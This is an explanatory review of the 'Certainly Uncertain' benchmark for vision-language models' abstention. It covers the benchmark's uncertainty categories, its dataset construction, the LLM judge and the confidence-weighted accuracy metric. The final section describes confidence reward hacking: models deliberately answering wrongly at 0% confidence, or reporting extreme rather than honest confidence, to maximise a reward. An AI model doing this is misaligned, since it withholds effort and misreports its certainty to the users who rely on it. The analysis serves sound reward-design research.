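# "Certainly Uncertain": a benchmark and metric for whether vision-language models know when they cannot answer

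## Missing knowledge, inherent unpredictability and the paper's five categories

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. If a user gives one a photograph of an empty street and asks what colour the car is, a good reply would point out that there is no car. Many VLMs name a colour anyway. Chandu, Li and colleagues (2024) studied such failures in *Certainly Uncertain*. They categorised the reasons a question about an image may have no definite answer, used these categories to build a dataset of about 178,000 questions, and proposed a new score for models' answers.

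Khyathi Raghavi Chandu, of the Allen Institute for AI, and Linjie Li, of the University of Washington and Microsoft, contributed equally to the paper. Their six co-authors came from the same three institutions and the company Samaya AI. *Certainly Uncertain* went online in July 2024, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, published a lightly revised version in 2025.

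The task in the paper is visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers a question about an image. A model abstains when it declines to give a definite answer. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer being correct, and its calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence each, about eighty of them should be correct. Calibration is separate from accuracy, so a model that puts 50% on every answer and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated but not very useful.

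"Certainly Uncertain" attributes errors such as naming the colour of a car that isn't there to the way VLMs are trained and tested. Standard training rewards a prediction regardless of the model's confidence and does little to encourage it to express uncertainty. Web data makes this worse, because the text that accompanies a picture online mostly describes what the picture shows. Benchmarks, too, consist mainly of questions with clear answers. If a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so a model tuned to that score should always guess. The paper gives its explanation in the introduction and doesn't try to measure how much of the failure it accounts for. The explanation is plausible, since a model has little chance to learn abstention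 from examples that hardly contain any. The paper's main concern is uses like medical diagnosis and financial forecasting, where people may act on an answer that deserved much less confidence.

### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

The sorting starts from a distinction much older than VLMs, between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge or information, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a standard survey by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, equates epistemic uncertainty with the reducible part of the total uncertainty and aleatoric uncertainty with the irreducible part. In its example, a weather forecaster who is quite certain that the chance of rain is 50% has aleatoric uncertainty about tomorrow. If she instead puts the chance at 20% on the basis of very little data, her doubt about that figure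 is epistemic, and more data would reduce it.

Chandu and colleagues adopt this distinction almost unchanged. They class uncertainty as epistemic if more information, better data or a better model would reduce it, and as aleatoric if it comes from unpredictability in the thing itself, which nothing can remove. Their example of the second kind is the result of a coin toss.

### The five categories

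Three of the five categories are epistemic and two are aleatoric. A question counts as unanswerable if its labeled correct response is some form of "I don't know". The dataset pairs each unanswerable question with a similar answerable one. A language model wrote most of the questions from instructions with worked examples, and nearly all the examples below come from those instructions.

*Knowledge* covers questions that need facts from outside the image. One example describes a lunch tray with buttered bread, fruit, a meatball, broccoli and a cookie. The question "How many calories in this meal?" counts as unanswerable. It is paired with an answerable question about the cuisine, whose expected answer is "English meal".

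*Complexity* covers questions that are too tedious or convoluted to answer. For an image of two giraffes among trees in a zoo, the unanswerable question is how many leaves there are. The answerable question is how many animal legs the image shows, which also takes some counting, but the answer is eight.

In the *extraneous* category, each question is about an object, such as a cat or a statue, that software has removed from the photograph. The software fills the gap so that the result looks natural. The same question about the original photograph serves as the answerable partner.

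*Temporal* questions are about events, mostly future ones, that can't be determined from the image. For example, an image shows two riders on rearing horses, and the question is whether they will fall.

*Ambiguity* covers questions with more than one reading. In the earlier giraffe example, one giraffe is eating leaves while the other stands next to a tree trunk, so "What is the giraffe doing?" could refer to either.

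### Cases that do not fit

"Certainly Uncertain" classifies the giraffe question as aleatoric, which means more information should not help. Yet asking "Which giraffe do you mean?" would quickly resolve it. The paper's instructions suggest as much when they ask for questions that have several possible answers "without clarification". A few lines later, they say such questions must not require additional information, even though a clarification is additional information.

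The temporal category has a similar problem. One of its examples is a photograph of an antique-style clock on a shelf, with the question "Is the clock still working?" Anyone could find out by watching the clock for a minute or two, so the photograph is only missing information, by the paper's own definition. The riders are a better case, because the outcome may be open at the moment of the photograph. But the instructions allow only questions that someone who saw what happened next could easily settle, so waiting would answer every temporal question that follows this rule. One can defend the label by saying that aleatoric means unpredictable *at the time of the photograph*, as a coin toss is before the coin lands. This defense works for the riders but not for the clock, and it fits poorly with the category's formal definition, which includes past events and refers to lacking access to all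 the relevant data.

Another example in the ambiguity category looks misplaced. The question is whether the photographer took an aerial view of people on elephants in a jungle from a tree, from a mountain or with a drone. That question is unambiguous and has one correct answer, but the photograph is not enough to determine it.

The boundaries of the epistemic categories are also unclear. A question about leaves "seen in the image" needs no further facts, since every visible leaf is already there. The answerer lacks only patience or skill, so complexity counts as epistemic only through the clause about building a better model. Whether a knowledge question can be answered depends on who is answering. The instructions rule out anything that would be difficult to learn even with outside knowledge, so a calorie count is supposed to be obtainable, and a model that knows enough about food could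 make a fair estimate from the photograph. The label "unanswerable" then describes the limits of a model's knowledge more than the question itself. The line between a guess and an answer is not very clear either. For the people on the elephants, "most likely tourists" counts as a proper answer, while the relationships between them count as unknowable.

The first problem with the extraneous category is that the paper defines it in two different ways. In the introduction, it is a case where parts of the necessary context are missing from the image. In section 2.1, it is the ability to notice and disregard elements of the image that are irrelevant to the question. Someone who disregards irrelevant elements can still reach an answer, but should abstain when necessary context is missing. The removed cat and statue fit only the introduction's definition, although the word "extraneous" suits the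 other one better. The ICLR version keeps both definitions.

It is also debatable whether a missing object creates any uncertainty. If the question is about a car and the image shows an empty street, a model has all the information it needs to reply that there is no car. The question rests on a false assumption, and the best response corrects it with full confidence. In one of the examples for this category, the question is what is on a man's head, and his head is bare. The question is classed as unanswerable, yet the accepted response is "Nothing", which is a definite and true answer.

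### The ambiguous questions that the paper left out

The way another dataset classifies unanswerable questions makes the ambiguity category harder to defend. For *UNK-VQA*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023) altered the image or the wording of existing VQA questions so that many no longer had an answer. Human annotators then judged the 10,000 results. When they found a question unanswerable, they chose one of four reasons, which included that it had multiple answers.

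Chandu and colleagues tested their models on UNK-VQA but excluded its ambiguous questions. They explain that when a question has several plausible answers, a model that lists them all should count as correct, so "I don't know" is the wrong target. This rule is sensible, and it applies just as well to their own giraffe example. The answer "One is eating leaves and the other is standing by a tree" is short, complete and true, and it probably tells the user what they wanted to know, but it counts as an error under the dataset's label.

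If anything, the rule fits the giraffe example better than it fits some of the questions it excluded, since anybody can describe two giraffes. Many of UNK-VQA's multiple-answer questions came from inserting a negation, and Guo and colleagues remark that the possible answers to such a question can be uncountable. For example, nobody can list everything that is *not* on a table.

Listing the possible answers works when the image shows what each reading of the question would need. It fails for a question about the photographer's position, since "a tree, a mountain or a drone" only repeats the options. A consistent version of the category would keep questions like the one about the photographer, probably under another name, and for the rest would accept either a full description or a clarifying question.

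### The general objection

Some of these cases are slips that a careful editor could fix. The giraffe and the clock reflect a deeper problem, which is that the same uncertainty can correctly be called either epistemic or aleatoric. Critics of that split have described the problem without reference to images. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a paper about uncertainty in chatbots, considers a conversation in which the text so far leaves the answer open. If the conversation is held fixed at that point, nothing in the text can settle the answer, and the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask another question or look something up, which makes the same uncertainty reducible and so epistemic.

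This creates a dilemma for *Certainly Uncertain*, whose benchmark consists of single turns with one image, one question and one answer. If nothing may be added after the question, a given model can no more find out the calorie count than whether the riders will fall, and all the categories look aleatoric for that model. If the system may ask, search or wait, nearly all of them become epistemic. It is hard to find a fixed set of permissions under which the calorie and giraffe questions are classified differently.

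The engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had drawn a similar conclusion for risk analysis in *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009). They classify an uncertainty by whether the person building the model sees a way to reduce it, calling it epistemic if so and aleatory (their word for aleatoric) if not.

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, give the point a mathematical form. Let *z* be the unknown thing, such as the right answer to the user's question, and let *p<sub>n</sub>* be the model's present beliefs about it. They measure the uncertainty in those beliefs, *h*, by the loss that the model expects if it takes the best action open to it. Then they subtract what would be left after unlimited further data:

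$$\text{reducible part} = h[p_n(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[h[p_\infty(z)]\big]$$

The last term and the split have no definite values until we specify π, the policy for gathering the data. Suppose the user is equally likely to mean either giraffe, so the uncertainty, measured as entropy, is one bit. A policy of taking more photographs of the enclosure would never reduce it, but asking the user would bring it to zero after one reply. The measure also depends on what counts as a loss. A user who only wants a caption for the photograph loses nothing from an answer that describes both animals, so for that user the uncertainty was zero from the start.

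Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, turned this into a proof. In it, a hidden coin flip determines the answer to the query, and the training data contains no trace of the flip. The field's usual measure classes all of the uncertainty as epistemic, yet no amount of such data reduces it, and a single observation from elsewhere removes it completely. The usual measure and the usual definition therefore cannot both hold. Young proposes three classes instead of two: aleatoric uncertainty, uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and uncertainty that only a different kind of data would reduce. The theorem concerns training data and not conversations, but the giraffe question has the same structure, because the animal the user has in mind is hidden like the coin flip and only the user can reveal it.

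None of the critics wants to ban the two words. Kirchhof and colleagues grant that the words convey a rough idea quickly and remain useful in training, for instance when choosing which new examples to label, but ask researchers to state exactly what they mean by them. The objection is also stronger for systems that can do more. The paper's split is rough for a model that can only reply once, and close to arbitrary for one that can open a browser or turn a camera. In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) complain that most research on uncertainty still centres on single questions, while language models increasingly work as interactive agents.

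### Labels by source, and what a label is for

In *VLM-UQBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) label uncertainty by its source rather than by whether it can be reduced. They credit *Certainly Uncertain* with detailed labels for individual questions, but find the two-way split a poor match for models that combine images with text. Their own labels are image, text and cross-modal, the last for problems with how the question and the picture fit together. They designed the labels to test whether a model's numerical uncertainty signals react to each source.

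The labels are based on VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind users. For each photograph and its question, five annotators had marked why people's answers might differ. A pair goes into the image group if at least four of the five blamed a low-quality picture and few blamed the question. It goes into the text group if the picture is fine and at least three called the question invalid or subjective. It goes into the cross-modal group if all five agreed that the question is ambiguous, or all five agreed that the answer is not in the image. Experts then removed doubtful cases. This procedure is more reliable than asking a language model to write an "ambiguous" question, because each label records what several people found wrong.

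However, the new labels barely distinguish between the five examples from *Certainly Uncertain*. The table applies both schemes to them. Its last column follows the rules of Wang and colleagues, who did not label these questions.

| Category and example | Family in the paper | What would settle it | Label by source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: calories in a meal | Epistemic | Nutrition tables and an estimate of the portions | Cross-modal |
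| Complexity: number of leaves | Epistemic | Patient counting, or a more capable model | None fits |
| Extraneous: colour of a missing car | Epistemic | Nothing more, once the model says there is no car | Cross-modal |
| Temporal: will the riders fall? | Aleatoric | Waiting | Cross-modal |
| Ambiguity: what is the giraffe doing? | Aleatoric | One question to the user | Cross-modal |

The five categories and labels by source mostly draw different distinctions. Four of the five categories fall in the same source group, cross-modal. In the benchmark, 113 of that group's 122 distinct items are there for ambiguity and only nine because the answer is absent from the image, so the group's results are weak evidence about how models handle missing evidence. Labels by source also have a clear place for a blurred or badly lit photograph, which the five categories lack.

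The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters when a model can do something about what it doesn't know. If the model only has to decide whether to answer, the reason for its uncertainty may be irrelevant, as the survey by Hüllermeier and Waegeman already noted. All five categories call for the same "I don't know", so classifying the clock example as epistemic or aleatoric doesn't change its score.

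The paper's best reply to this is in an appendix, where Chandu and colleagues suggest that knowing the category can help in choosing how to deal with the uncertainty. The examples support this. A system that recognises a knowledge question can look up the calories. If the question is ambiguous, it can ask the user which giraffe they mean, and with the riders it can decline to predict. Wang and colleagues justify their own labels similarly, since a bad photograph calls for a new one and a vague question for rephrasing. By this standard the five categories are worth keeping even if their two headings are not, because each heading covers questions that need different responses. The calories and the missing car are both epistemic, but a nutrition table helps only with the calories. Asking the user helps with the giraffes but not with the riders, though both are aleatoric.

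The dataset makes limited use of this advantage so far. It records a category for every question, but the expected reply is some form of "I don't know" whatever the cause, and a model gets no extra credit for giving the reason. Chandu and colleagues propose adding the reasons in future work. They also concede that a reasonable guess is sometimes better than either a plain answer or an abstention. This is probably true of the calorie question, since a rough range with a warning about portion sizes would help someone counting calories more than a refusal would.

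## How the questions were made and how answers are marked

GPT-4, then OpenAI's main language model, wrote the questions for four of the five categories from captions, without seeing the images. The captions came from DOCCI, a collection of about 15,000 images with long, detailed descriptions written by people. For each caption and category, Chandu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the caption, a definition and some worked examples, and asked for one answerable and one unanswerable question with their answers. This produced 24,200 questions in each of the knowledge, complexity, temporal and ambiguity categories.

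The label "unanswerable" is therefore based on what the researchers asked GPT-4 to write, not on an inspection of the picture. For example, one question in the knowledge category is "What is the name of the dog?" GPT-4 could tell that the caption gave no name, but a photograph might show one on a collar tag. Such cases are probably uncommon because DOCCI's captions are unusually thorough.

### Removing the spoon

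For the extraneous category, Chandu and colleagues changed the photograph instead of the question. In their example, the original question is "What is the spoon made of?" and the answer is "Metal". GPT-4 identifies the object that the question and answer depend on, which is the spoon. A program called Grounded-SAM finds the spoon in the photograph and outlines it. Another program, LaMa, deletes the outlined area and fills the gap with plausible background, which is called inpainting. With the spoon gone, the correct answer to the same question becomes "I don't know".

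Removing an object doesn't make every question unanswerable. GPT-4 is therefore instructed to name no object if the question is about the whole image, such as whether it is day or night. The instructions also exclude questions that could still be answered from the rest of the image. For example, if the question is what a person is standing on and the answer is a ski, removing the ski leaves a person obviously standing on snow.

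The source photographs come from two existing VQA datasets. For those from VQAv2, GPT-4V (a version of GPT-4 that accepts images) then receives the original and the edited photograph and writes a new question that can be answered only from the original. It is told to avoid yes/no questions and to prefer questions about an object's properties to questions about whether the object is present. This gave about 30,000 items, 24,000 for training and 6,000 for testing.

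A further 53,000 training items come from GQA, a dataset of questions that a program generated from lists of the objects in each photograph and their relationships. The researchers kept each question, removed every object with the relevant label from the photograph, and replaced the answer with a randomly chosen stock phrase, such as "I don't know" or "There is no" followed by the object's name.

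The dataset has 178,100 questions on 95,800 images, and about half of the questions are unanswerable. LaMa edited about 40,500 of the images. The paper's text gives around 110,000 caption-based questions, but the counts in its table add up to 96,800, and only the lower figure fits the total. The extraneous category, which covers missing objects, makes up half of the training questions but only a fifth of the test questions.

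### How reliable the labels are

Grounded-SAM may outline the wrong object, or LaMa may leave part of the right one in the image, and then the "unanswerable" question still has an answer. One of the authors therefore checked the 6,000 extraneous test items and discarded about 1,200 of them.

The paper reports no such check of the training items. If those from VQAv2 fail at the same rate, about 4,800 of the 24,000 are invalid. The error rate for the GQA items is harder to guess. Existing annotations show where the objects are, which should reduce errors, but nobody looked at the edited picture when choosing the question.

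The 20,000 caption-based test questions, four fifths of the test set, were not similarly checked in the 2024 version. Chandu and colleagues described the synthetic data in that version as "rigorously quality-checked", an overstatement, since one person reviewed about 3% of the questions. They added an appendix on human evaluation to the ICLR version.

GPT-4V could not have checked the questions itself. When the researchers gave it some of the unanswerable ones, it tried to answer them. Asked for the precise number of bottle caps in a crab made of them, it started counting, beginning with the legs and claws. Chandu and colleagues connect this to the "generative AI paradox", a hypothesis that models may not understand what they create. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4V was told to write questions that were too hard to answer, but when answering them it had to notice without a hint that they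 were too hard.

### How a language model marks the answers

A reply to the spoon question could be "I can't tell", "There is no spoon" or "I don't see one", and all of these should count as correct. A program that looks for an exact match would mark most of them wrong. Chandu and colleagues therefore adapted LAVE, an existing method in which a language model compares a response with a reference answer. Their version, LAVE<sub>idk</sub> ("idk" for "I don't know"), uses Mistral-7B, a small open-weight language model, as the judge and gives it the text but not the image.

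Mistral-7B begins by deciding whether the response is a refusal to answer. If it is, the scoring program replaces it with "I don't know". The reference answer gets the same treatment, except on benchmarks that already label each question as answerable or not, where the label decides. The score is then

$$\text{LAVE}_{\text{idk}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if both are "I don't know"} \\ 0 & \text{if only one is} \\ \text{LAVE}(\text{reference}, \text{response}) & \text{if neither is} \end{cases}$$

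In the last case, Mistral-7B compares the two answers and gives 0 for a wrong response, 0.5 for an incomplete or ambiguous one and 1 for a correct one. For example, one question is where in the image the bright white sky is mainly visible, and the reference answer is "At the top right of the view". The response "Above the trees" scored 0.5, and a response that denied the sky was bright white scored 0.

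The researchers tested the judge on 100 random items from the extraneous category, whose reference answers were all some form of "I don't know". Mistral-7B recognised 98% of these answers as refusals. GPT-4, a larger open-weight model and a human all reached 100%, but Mistral-7B was faster and cheaper. The test was easy because most reference answers in this category are short phrases that closely resemble the examples in the judge's instructions. Models often write longer replies that mix doubt with a guess, and those are harder to classify. Since all 100 answers were refusals, the test also couldn't show how often Mistral-7B mistakes a real answer for a refusal.

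The judge's instructions contain several such cases. For example, they count "Nothing" as a refusal, even when the question asks what an empty-handed person is holding. This does little harm in the extraneous category, where the reference answer is also a refusal. But if "Nothing" is the reference answer to an ordinary question, the judge changes that to "I don't know" as well, and gives full marks to a model that replies "I can't tell".

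A hedged answer still counts as an answer. When a question asks for the colour of a car that is missing from the image, "I am not sure, but I think the answer is blue" scores 0, the same as "blue". A response that starts by saying the colour is impossible to tell, and then lists common car colours, counts as a refusal and scores 1.

The order of the words can decide the score. One question, which the dataset labels unanswerable, asks about the calories in a lunch. Going by the instructions, "I can't tell from the image, but meals like this often have 500 to 700 calories" should score 1. An answer that is about as useful to the person asking, "I'm not sure, but I think it has 500 to 700 calories", should score 0. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's concession about best guesses.

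It also conflicts with the paper's main text, which lists a reasonable guess and a follow-up question among the ways to express "I don't know". The judge's instructions treat a guess such as "I think the answer is blue" as an answer. They have no example of a follow-up question, so the judge, Mistral-7B, decides whether "Which giraffe do you mean?" gets any credit.

A more serious weakness is that a refusal can score just as well when the reason it gives is false. A model that answers the question about the two giraffes with "There is no giraffe in the image" would get full marks, because the label is "unanswerable" and the judge isn't given the image.

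### Shortcuts to the right label

A model could also do well on the benchmark without comparing the question with the image if either one alone reveals whether the question is answerable. In the caption-based categories, both questions of a pair are about the same photograph, so only the wording could reveal this. The published samples suggest that it does. The unanswerable temporal questions include "Will it rain later in the day?" and "Will the cat successfully remove the sticker from its nose?", while their answerable partners start with "Is". The unanswerable complexity questions ask for an "exact" distance or how many balloons "exactly" form a number. A model that refused every question containing "will" or "exact" would get all of these right without looking at a picture. However, these few samples were chosen for a figure and may not be typical.

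In the extraneous category, a model can't tell from the wording whether a question is answerable, because the same question appears with both the original and the edited photograph. But it could learn to recognise edited images instead. All 38,200 edited photographs in the training data come with an unanswerable question, so any trace that LaMa leaves would reveal that the question is unanswerable. Chandu and colleagues say their images look more natural than those of UNK-VQA, which masks objects or copies them elsewhere, but a model may still detect edits that people don't notice.

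Some evidence suggests that inpainting affects what models write. In *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026), automatic captions for inpainted images scored lower than captions for the originals. On one common measure of word overlap, scores fell by about 7% to 29%, depending on the version of the inpainting software. The study used Stable Diffusion, not LaMa, and a worse caption doesn't prove that a model could tell which images were edited.

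Chandu and colleagues tested for this shortcut. They removed random objects from photographs but kept the one the question was about, so that some edited images had answerable questions. Performance "did not fluctuate significantly", and they left these images out of the final dataset. The result is mildly reassuring, but they give no figures and don't say which models or test data they used. If they only added the images to the training data and then used the ordinary test set, the result means little, because a model that relied on editing traces would still do well on that test. A better test would measure how often a trained model refuses to answer when the edit is irrelevant to the question.

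### What probes found in other benchmarks

He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, measured shortcuts directly in three other benchmarks. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight VLM, only the question or only the image. They recorded the model's internal state just before it would have started its reply, and trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict from that state whether the question was answerable. If a probe succeeds with only one of the two inputs, the benchmark's labels can be predicted without comparing the question with the image.

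On MM-UPD, a multiple-choice benchmark, the text-only probe was right 90% of the time. Its text included the answer options, and some of the benchmark's unanswerable questions had been made by removing options. On TUBench, the text-only probe was right 69% of the time. In one part of TUBench, blanked-out table cells make the questions unanswerable, and an image-only probe was right more than 99% of the time on that part.

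UNK-VQA did much better, with the text-only probe scoring 54%. That is no better than always predicting "unanswerable", since 54% of the questions were unanswerable. Kim, Song and Lim (2026), in *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, got a similar result with an older model, InstructBLIP. Their probe of the model's representation of the question ranked an answerable item above an unanswerable one 51% of the time, where chance is 50%. But none of their methods got above about 54%, even those that used the image, so their result may have more to do with InstructBLIP's limits than with the wording of the questions.

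He and Chen cite *Certainly Uncertain* but did not probe it, and no other published study seems to have done so. The good result for UNK-VQA doesn't apply here because that dataset's questions are altered versions of ones people wrote, while GPT-4 wrote the caption-based questions in *Certainly Uncertain* under separate instructions for each label. If the samples are typical, a text-only probe would do well on the four caption-based categories and no better than chance on the extraneous one. If LaMa leaves usable traces, an image-only probe would do well on the extraneous category and no better than chance on the other four. Anyone with the dataset could run both probes with little compute.

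### Filtering the shortcuts out

For their own benchmark, VAD-R, He and Chen tried to remove the clues. They also started from DOCCI but left the photographs unedited, so there are no editing traces. A large language model, Qwen3.5-122B, wrote the questions, and 30,386 remained after a first quality filter. He and Chen then trained a text-only probe and kept the 8,357 questions on which it did worst, roughly a third of the total. Of these, 4,066 were unanswerable. This rule would probably drop an unanswerable question that starts with "Will" but might keep an answerable one.

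Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, compared each unanswerable question with its photograph and accepted only 926. He and Chen added the same number of answerable questions, for a total of 1,852. On the 300 test questions, new probes given only the text or only the image were right 48% of the time, no better than chance. The text-only result is partly a product of the filtering, which used the same VLM as the final test, so a different model might still find clues.

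The filter also tends to keep mislabelled questions, because a probe does as badly on them as on questions without clues. For example, it will tend to keep a question that sounds answerable and is answerable but is labelled unanswerable. This may be part of the reason why Qwen3.6-27B rejected more than three quarters of the questions labelled unanswerable, so that rate is not a fair estimate for the caption-based questions in *Certainly Uncertain*. A benchmark that filters for difficulty therefore also needs a check against the photographs. Even after that check, a human expert who reviewed 100 of VAD-R's test questions found six wrong annotations and one borderline case.

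## Confidence-weighted accuracy and what it showed about existing models

A model's confidence doesn't affect its accuracy score. If it names the colour of a car that isn't in the image, it scores 0 whether its confidence was 95% or 20%, although 20% would have given the user a good reason to check.

The usual measure of calibration has the opposite weakness. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts a model's answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. In the version that Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, use, there are ten groups:

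$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{average confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers and |*B<sub>m</sub>*| is the number in group *m*. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and gives 40 answers with 50% confidence and gets 20 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and zero, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. A lower ECE is better, but a model with a low ECE isn't necessarily accurate.

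Chandu and colleagues wanted a single number that reflects both accuracy and confidence. They also considered two measures for systems that abstain below some confidence threshold: coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and risk, its error rate on those questions. They objected that coverage ignores accuracy, while risk reduces confidence to a yes or a no.

### How the score works

After a model has answered a question, the researchers ask it whether its own answer is correct. They take the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word and ignore all other words:

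$$P = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the confidence *P* is 0.75. Let *s* be the answer's LAVE<sub>idk</sub> score, which is 0, 0.5 or 1. Then

$$\text{confidence-weighted accuracy} = \begin{cases} s \times P & \text{if } s > 0 \\ -P & \text{if } s = 0 \end{cases}$$

A correct answer earns 0.9 points at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.3 points at a confidence of 0.3. A wrong answer loses as many points as a correct answer would earn at the same confidence. A half-correct answer at a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.45 points. The average over all questions, multiplied by 100, lies between −100 and 100.

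Abstentions go through the same check, so a model that replies "I don't know" must then judge whether "I don't know" is correct. This is a strange question, because a model asked about a car on an empty street could reasonably reply that the correct answer is "There is no car". Chandu and colleagues found that models were much less confident when they abstained than when they answered unanswerable questions, and the wording of the check may explain part of the difference.

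### Results for the models of 2024

Chandu and colleagues tested seven models that they had not trained on their data. The table shows four of them. LLaVA and Qwen-VL are families of open-weight VLMs, and "7B" and "34B" mean 7 billion and 34 billion parameters.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Confidence-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.46 | 0.47 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 63.87 | 13.45 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 66.60 | 32.47 |
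| GPT-4V | 71.70 | not available |

Half of the test questions are unanswerable, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would be about 50% accurate. LLaVA-1.5-7B and its 13B version both scored lower, with the 13B version at 47.88%. GPT-4V has no confidence-weighted score because the researchers had no access to its confidence. They also tested it on only 100 questions per category, so its accuracy could be off by about four points in either direction by chance.

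Accuracy and confidence-weighted accuracy can rank models differently. LLaVA-1.6-7B had an accuracy of 54.07%, almost ten points below Qwen-VL-Chat, but its confidence-weighted accuracy was higher, at 20.47.

Among the epistemic categories, the models did worst on extraneous, in which the object has been removed from the image. Of the two aleatoric categories, they did worse on ambiguity. Extraneous is the only category in which the question's wording can't reveal the label, so scores in the others may overstate how well the models compared the question with the image. The low scores for ambiguity may be partly due to doubtful labels.

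### Does the gap show poor calibration?

Every model scored far lower on confidence-weighted accuracy than on plain accuracy. Chandu and colleagues infer that the models were too confident when wrong or not confident enough when right, and so were poorly calibrated.

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that this doesn't follow. Suppose an answer is right with probability *q*, and ignore half credit. The model gains *P* with probability *q* and loses *P* with probability 1 − *q*, so its expected score is

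$$qP - (1-q)P = P(2q-1)$$

A model that is right two times out of three and always has a confidence of 2/3 is perfectly calibrated. Its accuracy is 67, but its confidence-weighted accuracy is only 2/3 × 1/3, or 22 on the scale of 100, so there is a 45-point gap without any miscalibration. If the model gave the same answers with 100% confidence, its confidence-weighted accuracy would rise by half, to 33, even though its calibration would be much worse, with an ECE of 0.33 instead of zero.

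This is because, for a given *q*, the expected score is linear in *P*. A model therefore scores best by reporting 100% confidence if its answer is more likely right than wrong, and 0% if it is more likely wrong. Reporting its honest confidence is never the best choice unless it is completely sure.

The same arithmetic applies to the published results. With Qwen-VL-Chat's accuracy, a perfectly calibrated model that had the same confidence in every answer would score about 18, not far above the actual 13.45. If Qwen-VL-Chat had given the same answers with full confidence, it would have scored at least 28, twice its actual score. LLaVA-1.6-34B scored 32.47, and full confidence would have given it at least 33. The score alone doesn't show whether its confidence was much higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which would be useful, or close to 100% for nearly everything, which would not.

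The conclusion that the models were poorly calibrated is probably still correct, because the paper has better evidence for it. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.79 for Qwen-VL-Chat and 0.62 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. These figures are very high, though they seem to cover only the unanswerable questions, since the column is marked "IDK".

Chandu and colleagues also tried replacing Qwen-VL-Chat's answer with "I don't know" whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. They searched thresholds up to 0.99, because models were often overconfident, and chose the best one for each data split. Accuracy rose by only three points, to 66.91%, and fell slightly on the aleatoric questions. If low confidence had been a good sign of a wrong answer, the gain should have been larger.

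### Honest confidence and the Brier score

A *proper scoring rule* is one on which honest confidence gets the best expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the result, where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected value is

$$q(1-P)^2 + (1-q)P^2$$

which is lowest, and therefore best, at *P* = *q*. The model that is right two times out of three gets 0.22 with honest confidence and 0.33 with full confidence. By coincidence these are the same two numbers as before, but here the lower one is better, so the honest model wins.

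Chandu and colleagues designed confidence-weighted accuracy to compare models, and required only that it correlate positively with accuracy and negatively with ECE. It did both across the model variants in their experiments, and its negative correlation with ECE was stronger than plain accuracy's. It can also distinguish models with similar accuracy. After training on the new dataset mixed with LLaVA's own, the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 were both about 80% accurate, but their confidence-weighted scores were 32 and 42. The larger model also had a lower ECE, at 0.47 against 0.64.

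This defence is fair for models that nobody has optimised for the score, but it is somewhat weaker than it looks because the correlations come only from the extraneous questions. Many of the variants had also been trained on the new dataset, which tended to improve accuracy and calibration together, so any score that combines the two would correlate with both.

### As a training reward

The flaw would matter more if the metric were used as a reward in training, which the paper suggests at the end. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. With this metric as the reward, training would push the model's confidence towards 0% or 100%, and a user could no longer tell an answer that is 60% likely to be right from one that is 99% likely.

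In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) set out conditions for a good reward of this type. It should be a proper scoring rule, and an honest model should expect more reward the more likely it is to be right. They call the second condition "best effort" because a reward that violates it can favor a deliberately wrong answer.

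They don't discuss confidence-weighted accuracy, but it fails both conditions. A model that has a 25% chance of being right and honestly reports 25% confidence expects to lose 0.125 points. It would lose nothing if it instead gave an answer it knew was wrong and reported 0% confidence.

The Brier score also fails as the only reward, because a model can get a perfect score by deliberately answering every question wrongly and reporting 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues call this "confidence reward hacking" and found that it can happen on practical datasets, with models giving up on some questions. Adding a point for a correct answer and then subtracting the Brier score fixes this. The table gives the expected reward under four schemes for a question that the model can get right two times out of three.

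| Reward | Best answer, 67% confidence | Best answer, 100% confidence | Deliberately wrong, 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Confidence-weighted accuracy | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Minus the Brier score | −0.22 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Correctness minus the Brier score | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0 |

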